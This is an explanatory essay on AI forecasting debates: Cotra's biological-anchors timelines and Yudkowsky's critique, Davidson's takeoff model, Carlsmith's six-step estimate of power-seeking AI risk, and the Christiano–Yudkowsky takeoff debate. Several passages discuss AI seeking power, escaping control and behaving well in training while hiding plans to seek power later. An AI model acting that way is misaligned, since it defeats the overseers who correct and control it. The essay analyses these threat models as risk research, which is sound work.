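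| Anchor | Central estimate of training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long horizon 20, while Alexander gives the short horizon 20 and the long horizon 15. The central estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion.

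### From a requirement to a year

To turn these figures into a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, from $1 for 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Prices had recently fallen more slowly than that, but she expected new chips to restore the faster pace. Finally, she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 expected a far lower figure for 2025.

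The most heavily weighted anchor is the medium horizon. At the bottom of its range, a horizon of 1,000 seconds, training takes 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods. If better algorithms halve that requirement every two and a half years and the price of compute falls at the same rate, each falls fourfold every five years, and the cost of the training run falls sixteenfold.

| Year | FLOP required | Price of 10^17 FLOP | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
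|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^33 | $1 | $10 quadrillion | – |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 25 cents | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 6.3 × 10^31 | 6.3 cents | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10^31 | 1.6 cents | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10^30 | 0.4 cents | $153 billion | $181 billion |

The budget overtakes the cost just before 2040, at *t* = 2039.8, when the cost, 10^16 × 2^(−0.8(*t* − 2020)), equals the budget, 10^9 × 2^(0.5(*t* − 2025)). Starting from the middle of the medium range, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, moves the date only to about 2044, because thirty times more computation is only about five more doublings.

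Cotra's full model gives later dates than this example because about a third of the weight is on anchors that need far more computation, or on the chance that none of the anchors is high enough. She also capped the trends, so that spending, for example, could not exceed 1 per cent of the largest national economy's output. Her combined distribution gave transformative AI about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

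Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, and assumed slower declines in computing prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He found this stability slightly suspicious. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did a survey of AI researchers and the forecasting site Metaculus, even though the anchors rested on uncertain assumptions. But some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the small shift in the median did not show that each input mattered little.

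### Yudkowsky's reply

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of earlier forecasters and, at the end, of Open Philanthropy. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

Yudkowsky's essay begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it, and human-level AI would arrive, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost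 no information about the other two factors. He makes the same criticism of an online forecaster from about 2006, who had counted some 10^43 operations in the evolution of the brain and concluded that AGI was a long way off.

His main argument is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that people reject that comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy, and that they accept the comparison of computation only because they know so little about how either brains or future AIs use it.

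Yudkowsky also argues that the method now known to need the least computing power will not keep that position for thirty years. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined the predictions of 107 separate models, because nobody yet knew how to get better results by training one huge network. A forecaster in 2007 could not have foreseen the later move to very large neural networks, and Yudkowsky thinks Cotra was equally unable to foresee what would come next. When his imagined Open Philanthropy replies that the model already allows for better algorithms, he objects that the allowance is too small. The model assumes that the computing requirement halves every two or three years. This would mean that researchers could reproduce the AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power, which he finds absurd.

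He also cites "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 did. He thinks people should throw out the calculation and admit ignorance, because it shouldn't influence their thinking at all.

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks how he can call the estimate worthless and also say that its date is too late. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He replies that the biological calculation provides very little information about the date, and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons, based on his own model. He gave no median, though he accepted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. According to Alexander, he had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

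### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky replied the same month with *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought much of the essay attacked an assumption Cotra had not made, that transformative AI would be built by training a giant network with 2020 methods. Cotra had estimated when that expensive route would become affordable, reasoning that by then somebody would have taken it or found something cheaper. Karnofsky presents this as the reason the method is useful even to people who accept most of the criticisms. A discovery that made AI cheaper would bring the date forward, but the calculation would still show roughly how late transformative AI could arrive.

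The bound holds only if the expensive route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained as in 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that approach would probably succeed with decades of further work. He also doubted that a wholly new approach would take over by 2040, since neural networks had produced most of the advances of the previous decade. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. On that view, a forecast based on AI's inputs should give the most weight to computing power.

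Karnofsky was also less impressed by Platt's law. He wrote that past forecasts did not fit it closely, and that people who relied on Cotra's report had reached very different medians, some of fifteen years or less. He thought Moravec's forecast looked rather good compared with the common belief in 1988 that AI was nowhere in sight. If transformative AI arrived around 2060, as Karnofsky expected, Moravec's prediction of 2010 to 2020 would have been a respectable attempt, and it would look better still if AI arrived sooner, as Yudkowsky expected.

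But if the calculation gives a soft upper limit, as Karnofsky argued, then a best guess should be earlier than 2050. Cotra acknowledged that her method probably overstated the time needed in the long run, because people might find another route. She kept 2050 as a central estimate because other considerations pointed to a later date, including bottlenecks such as data and regulation, and a general burden of proof on dramatic claims. Karnofsky wrote that they both tended to adjust towards later dates for this reason, he more than she, and his median was about ten years later than hers.

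### Who was using the outside view?

In her report, Cotra modelled the technology, which does not fit the claim that leading effective altruists used base rates instead. She estimated the brain's computing speed, the size of the neural network, the data needed to train it and the money available to pay for it. She published her spreadsheet so that readers could change the assumptions. Yudkowsky replied with both a causal argument about computation and a list of people who had tried something similar and failed.

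That list is a reference class, and a weak one by Yudkowsky's own standard, because its cases differ in kind. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain, the online forecaster estimated the computation of evolution, and Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a neural network. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the essay that past failures could justify some suspicion but could not settle a new argument. He wrote that he held these failures against Cotra because she was repeating the underlying mistake, so his case depends on his causal argument for that claim. The list alone would not support his view that 2050 was too late, since Moravec had predicted AI too early. Yudkowsky had also predicted it too early. At nineteen, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control. A forecaster who corrected for this record would choose a later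 date, not an earlier one.

Yudkowsky can reply that Cotra's model was really an outside view. Two of its three trends were extrapolations, and she used the brain as a past case from which to estimate the next one. Epoch AI also describes the anchors as a search for a reference class. Yudkowsky's objection was that an AI project and the evolution of a brain are too different for either to supply a base rate for the other. That objection concerns whether one comparison is sound, and people could accept it while still thinking that Cotra had tried to model AI directly.

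His complaint applies better to the burden of proof, which was a general reluctance to accept an early date and was added after the modelling. Someone who dropped that reluctance and treated the model as an upper limit would have expected transformative AI before 2050, though the model did not show how much earlier.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Other Open Philanthropy staff were already changing the model. In Cotra's version, algorithms and chips improve at set rates no matter how capable AI becomes. But AI systems that could do some of the research would speed up progress in both, as Yudkowsky had argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil in about 2004 and against Hanson in 2008.

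Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, added a feedback loop in his compute-centric takeoff model. As training runs grow, AI does more of the work of improving AI, which makes the next training run more effective. The model estimates the speed of takeoff as well as its date. According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

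A contributor who did much of the engineering for Davidson's report has since written that its basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest, the month of Yudkowsky's essay and about a year before ChatGPT's release. By this account, Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and the report came out in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the shorter date was not just a reaction to ChatGPT, and that people at Open Philanthropy were already working on the acceleration that Yudkowsky had long argued for. Adding a causal mechanism for that acceleration to Cotra's model brought the date forward by about ten years.

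### The inputs by 2026

By 2022, Cotra had also brought her own median forward, to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she recalled that her 2020 figures, including a chance of about 15 per cent by 2036, had been close to her overall view at the time. In 2026, Alexander guessed that her median was probably earlier still.

He compared the model with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. They had not allowed for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was on algorithms, which had improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent they expected. *Effective compute*, which combines all these inputs by adjusting computation for better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year. Alexander puts the forecast at 3.6-fold, and the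 rates in the worked example, which apply after 2025, come to about 2.5-fold.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not yet at transformative AI. In the worked example, using the 16-month figure without her adjustment moves the date from 2040 to 2036. Using the measured rate, a threefold gain each year, moves it to 2030. That matches what John Crox found in 2025 when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. Alexander thinks the image test was a poor guide because it had become easy, so researchers had already found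 most of the simple improvements, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty left to find.

So the largest error came from a trend in one paper and from Cotra's causal argument for forecasting slower progress than that trend. More modelling would have helped only if it had led her to a better number, and relying more on the trend would have brought her closer. Some critics identified this weakness. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, and mentioned the algorithm forecast in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that Cotra had made the whole forecast too confident by using single values for important inputs instead of ranges.

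Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for arguing, correctly, that Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was far too small. But he expected the missing progress to come from a change of approach, and Alexander sees no change that large since 2020. The closest candidate is the shift around 2024 to systems that use more computation to work through each answer. Alexander also argues that returns to scale have mostly held up, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would soon stall. However, later systems differ enough from that design that the guess is hard to judge.

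The anchors are harder to check. Alexander believes the short horizon is already ruled out, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, finds that these systems can do tasks that take people hours, yet they have not transformed the economy. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is about how soon the training process gets useful feedback, so METR's results are only a loose test of it. Alexander also notes that discarding every anchor except the middle one would hardly change the date.

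Alexander concludes that a median in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". His evidence about the inputs is strong, because people have measured what happened in the years since the forecast, but his evidence about the date is weaker, because he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones and nobody has built an AI that meets Cotra's definition. Growth in spending could also slow before 2030. Yudkowsky maintains that he told Cotra only that neither of them knew, and that he gave a direction because people insisted on one. One participant in the 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's beliefs replied that Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and similar remarks implied a median of 2028 to 2030. He argued that Cotra's explicit forecast will have been closer than Yudkowsky's implied one if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037.

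## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI risk

Cotra had forecast when the technology would arrive, but not how dangerous it would be. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the main argument for an AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Yudkowsky later criticised Open Philanthropy for the report, arguing that Carlsmith's figure was so low because he had made a familiar error in handling probabilities.

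### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. Because power helps with almost any objective, an APS system with faulty objectives might try to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend. Carlsmith counts a system as aligned in practice if it never does this in the situations it actually encounters.

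Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
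| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65 per cent on expert opinion, other Open Philanthropy research and his own judgement. He doubted premise 2 because collections of narrow programs might do most of the valuable work without any of them planning strategically. On premise 3, he expected full alignment to be very difficult with current methods, in which engineers select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's objectives. But he thought developers might train away most power-seeking, catch many problems in tests, and hold back doubtful systems for fear of lawsuits or a public backlash.

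For premise 4, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning, though less responsible developers might press on and force others to keep up. Premise 5 requires far more than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. That is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might still regain control afterward.

Small changes to each of the six probabilities can change their product a great deal. Inputs of 85, 90, 70, 85, 70 and 95 per cent give about 30 per cent, six times Carlsmith's result, although none of them is 100 per cent. Carlsmith tried low and high inputs and got results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

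In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting the risk above 10 per cent, without explaining why. Shorter timelines alone probably don't explain the change, because even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to just under 10 per cent. He may have become more worried about what happens once people build such systems, or about catastrophes that don't fit his premises, for which he had originally added a percentage point or two.

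Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In his replies, Carlsmith says he was thinking about revising premise 5, because a failure that does a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in a complete loss of control than he had assumed. Doubling its probability to 80 per cent would bring the product of the six probabilities to a little over 10 per cent.

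### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for US president, and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. Trump went on to win the nomination, though multiplying the six chances together gives 1 in 64, which *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) rounds to 2 per cent.

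Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the *multiple stage fallacy*. Anyone can divide the path to an outcome into more stages, and because people are reluctant to give a stage a probability of 98 or 99 per cent, each division tends to make the outcome look less likely. People may also estimate the later stages without imagining that the earlier ones really happened. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver judged the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump, instead of asking what he would believe after watching Trump pass the earlier ones. A list of necessary stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

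Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each late stage, so once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets then gave him 74 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website for explaining technical ideas, grants that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. Silver's clearer mistake was his estimate for the late stages.

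A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80 per cent chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing any single stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or 11 per cent. If he has already passed four, he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent.

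Multiplying is still correct, because the probability of A and B always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The difficulty is estimating the probability of B given A. Forecasters who doubt there will be a catastrophe have kept using such chains of probabilities, and the blogger Matthew Adelstein later used one to reach an estimate of 2.6 per cent.

Carlsmith knew the objection and cited Yudkowsky on it. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak reassurance, because he admitted that he had tried to make the two versions agree and was by then used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that finding a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

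### Soares's review and Carlsmith's defence

Soares praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but thought the true figure was far higher. On the three-premise version he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He then guessed that his answers to the six-premise version would produce a lower figure, and they produced 69 per cent.

Soares argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain drift towards 50 per cent on every step. This pushes a six-step estimate towards 1.6 per cent and a three-step estimate towards 12.5 per cent, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent was between the two. Soares's own total fell by only eight points when he doubled the number of steps, but the effect is larger for someone whose answers are closer to 50 per cent, as Carlsmith's were. Even so, Soares thought the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and his own 77 per cent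 was wide enough to mean they disagreed about AI as well as about arithmetic.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed partly about how developers would behave under pressure. Soares expected them to release systems with visible faults because a rival was about to release something worse. He said that hoping alignment will be easy is like a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs. Carlsmith expected developers to have years of experience with weaker systems, which they could release in limited settings and withdraw when something went wrong.

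They also disagreed about whether the world would get a warning and act on it. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that governments would fail to act on a warning anyway. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion, and he was confident that countries still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive but mentioned Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. As in the 2008 debate, each could point to a reasonable past case, but neither settles how governments would respond to a rogue AI.

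One reader of the exchange found MIRI's reasons for expecting misalignment plausible but could not see how they justified more than 95 per cent confidence, given how unclear the concepts were and how little anyone knew about systems that did not exist yet. This objection to Soares's numbers is fair, because reluctance to give extreme probabilities is an error only when the evidence supports them.

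Carlsmith defended breaking arguments into steps, since some claims do require several unlikely things to happen. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and to make anything that links the steps a separate premise. For Trump, that premise might be that he is a very effective campaigner, which corresponds to the candidate being strong in the example above.

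Carlsmith suggested three things that might link his own premises in the same way: a sudden takeoff, general incompetence in society, or Yudkowsky being broadly right about AI. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds.

He also sketched a two-step argument, based on the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance that MIRI's researchers are right about the danger. With a 65 per cent chance of AGI (the figure he gave for APS systems) and a 20 per cent chance that MIRI is right to put the risk at 90 per cent, the risk comes to nearly 12 per cent, before counting any risk if MIRI is wrong. Even this limited deference to the pessimists would have more than doubled Carlsmith's original estimate.

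Soares replied that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent, though Soares said these were not his own numbers. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy version of the problem. His answer applies Yudkowsky's complaint about omitted routes to a pessimistic argument.

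*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that lists of alternative routes can mislead too. If someone names six independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 47 per cent. Soares made a related point about Carlsmith's optimistic restatement of his argument, in which any one of several premises was enough for survival. Someone who is unsure about six such premises and gives each a 50 per cent chance would, treating them as independent, put the chance of survival at 63 in 64. So the choice to describe either catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires every step can influence the estimate before anyone has considered the evidence.

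### One questionnaire, very different answers

Open Philanthropy invited philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. It also agreed to pay the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a separate review by superforecasters.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the risk at about 0.5 per cent. He later became known for predicting very fast AI progress, but in 2021 he gave APS systems only a 25 per cent chance of being feasible by 2070. Another reviewer, whose answers have the same title, put the risk at 0.4 per cent. This reviewer is probably Ben Garfinkel, since Carlsmith thanks the reviewer for earlier work analysing arguments about AI risk.

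| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Probably Garfinkel | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | about 24% together with premise 2 | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | – | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 50% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 30% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
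| Product | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 69% |

That reviewer's total implies the 24 per cent figure. The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of about 170, and no single premise accounts for the gap. Soares's answers on the six premises are higher than Aschenbrenner's by factors of 3.4, 1.25, 2.25, 1.5, 4.75 and 2, which multiply to about 130.

The template helps show where people disagree. Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on premises 2, 3 and 4, but disagreed about whether humans would lose control permanently. Another reviewer, probably Garfinkel, named premise 3 as the main disagreement. These comparisons are approximate, though, because people interpreted the premises differently. Soares used his own idea of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's definition. The reviewer with the lowest total found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately and would rather have skipped premise 4.

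Aschenbrenner may also have made the mistake Yudkowsky described. He wrote that his 20 per cent for premise 5 mostly covered losses of power that would be catastrophic. If so, premise 6 should have been close to certain, but he gave it 50 per cent, apparently counting the same doubt twice. Using Carlsmith's 95 per cent for premise 6 would have roughly doubled his total to about 1 per cent, still far below Carlsmith's.

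Averaging the four totals does not give a dependable answer either. The ordinary average is about 19 per cent, mostly because of Soares's total, while the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 3 per cent. Forecasters can argue for either average, but these reviewers were invited individuals, and nobody had a way to test which of them judged such questions well.

### Inside view, outside view or both

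The reviewers' risk estimates do not correspond neatly to their methods. Aschenbrenner relied on something like an outside view. He thinks people, companies and countries would often misuse power but that competition usually keeps them in check, and he gave China and Amazon as examples. He expected competition to restrain AI systems in the same way. Carlsmith replied that humans have kept one another in check throughout their history, yet chimpanzees still lost control of their future to humans as a group, so rival AI systems could likewise restrain one another and still leave people powerless.

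The reviewer gave a slightly lower estimate because they doubted that rewarding good behaviour in a personal assistant would accidentally produce a system able to conquer the world. Training would first produce clumsy attempts at conquest, which people would notice and penalise. The reviewer also argued that some failures are unnatural for a product. A plane can easily crash, but no sensible way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. Carlsmith liked the comparison, but he mainly feared a system that behaves well in training because it plans to seek power later. People would then reward the good behaviour and strengthen the hidden plan. The reviewer agreed that planning could make such problems harder to see, but remained unsure how much risk it added.

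This is a low estimate from an inside view. David Thorstad, another invited reviewer, also examines the mechanism. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that other researchers have used to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Soares argued mostly from how he expected AI to work, but he also appealed to the history of invention and to the pandemic. A reader who knew only that someone had modelled the technology could not tell whether their estimate was 0.4 per cent or 69 per cent.

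Carlsmith's report is mainly an inside view. He set out how a catastrophe might happen and explained why each step could fail, rather than taking his 5 per cent from a set of past technologies or predictions of doom. Yudkowsky's objection to the report is therefore different from his general complaint about base rates and deference. He thinks Carlsmith combined his judgements badly, which someone can do even when reasoning entirely from causes.

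But outside views also influenced the estimate. Carlsmith had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which lowered his number. He also worried that his friends and colleagues were unusually concerned about AI and might have made him too alarmed. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his probabilities, which is close to the intuitive mixing that Kokotajlo criticised the same year. Carlsmith did not publish the figures he would have given without these doubts, so readers can't tell how much they lowered his estimate.

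## Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual or abrupt progress

Carlsmith thought a sudden takeoff might make several of his six premises come true together. Paul Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, and after Hanson he became Yudkowsky's main opponent on the subject. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's ratings that made ChatGPT possible. In a 2018 essay he argued that AI would transform the world economy before anyone built a system powerful enough to take over. He and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021 and agreed to test their views with a forecast about a mathematics competition for school students. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer. By November 2026 Christiano was warning that AI might take over within a year.

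### Measuring a gradual takeoff

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. AI Impacts compares this with the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

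An example from the LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as large. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 1, along with a case where AI output grows tenfold each year.

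| Year | AI output, tripling | Total output | AI output, tenfold growth | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the four years to year 0. Ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so this takeoff just meets Christiano's definition of slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only an eighth in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases. The definition tests only speed, so a fast result would not mean that anyone had made a sudden breakthrough.

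Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of a machine is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would itself change the world. He argued that anyone who could raise the money for an AI capable of taking over could have raised half as much six months earlier for one that made enormous profits. He thought the history of technology mostly fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

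Yudkowsky's old comparison between humans and chimpanzees posed a problem for Christiano's argument that progress would be gradual. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability. He expected AI developers to improve usefulness step by step because they will work on it directly. In early 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a 30 per cent chance.

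### Yudkowsky's thresholds

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section and then argued about it with Christiano. MIRI published the exchange late that year (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agreed that any dangerous AI would have precursors, but Yudkowsky doubted that the precursors would have much effect on the world. As analogies, he said he knew of no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's design a year earlier and handled a tenth of its transactions.

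One of Yudkowsky's analogies was a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the number shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If each has 1.001 times as many, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves itself to cross a similar threshold, where a small change makes a large difference.

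He also drew a different lesson from chimpanzees, arguing that because evolution changes only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to produce a mind that could learn nuclear physics. Evolution had not selected for that ability, but the result showed that such designs exist. AI developers might find one before weaker AI had spread through the economy.

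Yudkowsky expected laws and bureaucracy to delay that spread. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting it approved, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He expected world output to grow at its usual rate until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the regulators, and then everyone would die. He thought everyone would die after a gradual takeoff too, so for him the speed of takeoff mattered more for how much warning people would get than for whether they would survive.

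These objections show that small technical steps can have sudden effects, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky picked his own examples, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb and DeepMind's AlphaGo. He conceded that historical accounts may focus on the more interesting cases.

### Two methods and no agreed bet

Christiano wanted to choose a measure of progress, extend its trend, and estimate when AI's contribution would equal that of humans. For Go, he suggested plotting playing strength against time or research spending. He thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, and he expected such jumps to be much rarer in an industry that was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding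 model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point AI would make the whole field advance twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … months adds up to 24. So his gradual takeoff also ends in an explosion, but people would see AI speeding up research first.

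Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure progress in AI, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of it would be. He said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and many programmers adopted it. He was more confident in his predictions about what happens after AI passes the threshold.

Christiano mostly extrapolated trends, and Yudkowsky mostly reasoned about how minds and feedback loops work, but each also used the other's method. Christiano explained smooth progress by arguing that many well-funded competitors would already have tried every promising route. Yudkowsky answered with historical cases in which an important invention came from a project that few others had thought worth funding. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and dismissed each counterexample as belonging to the wrong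 reference class. He also thought Christiano's picture of investors who miss nothing came from the same modesty he had attacked in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano expected steady gains in many industries, but Yudkowsky's theory allowed for steady gains, sudden leaps or very little until shortly before the end of the world. Yudkowsky considered betting against one specific growth path for Codex, so that he would win on any other outcome. That bet did not suit Christiano, who was confident only that Codex's value would not jump. They also considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in a year. Yudkowsky accepted that AI-driven growth on that scale would favour Christiano, but he could win such a bet only when the world was about to end. Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia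 would lose its large markup, but Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast.

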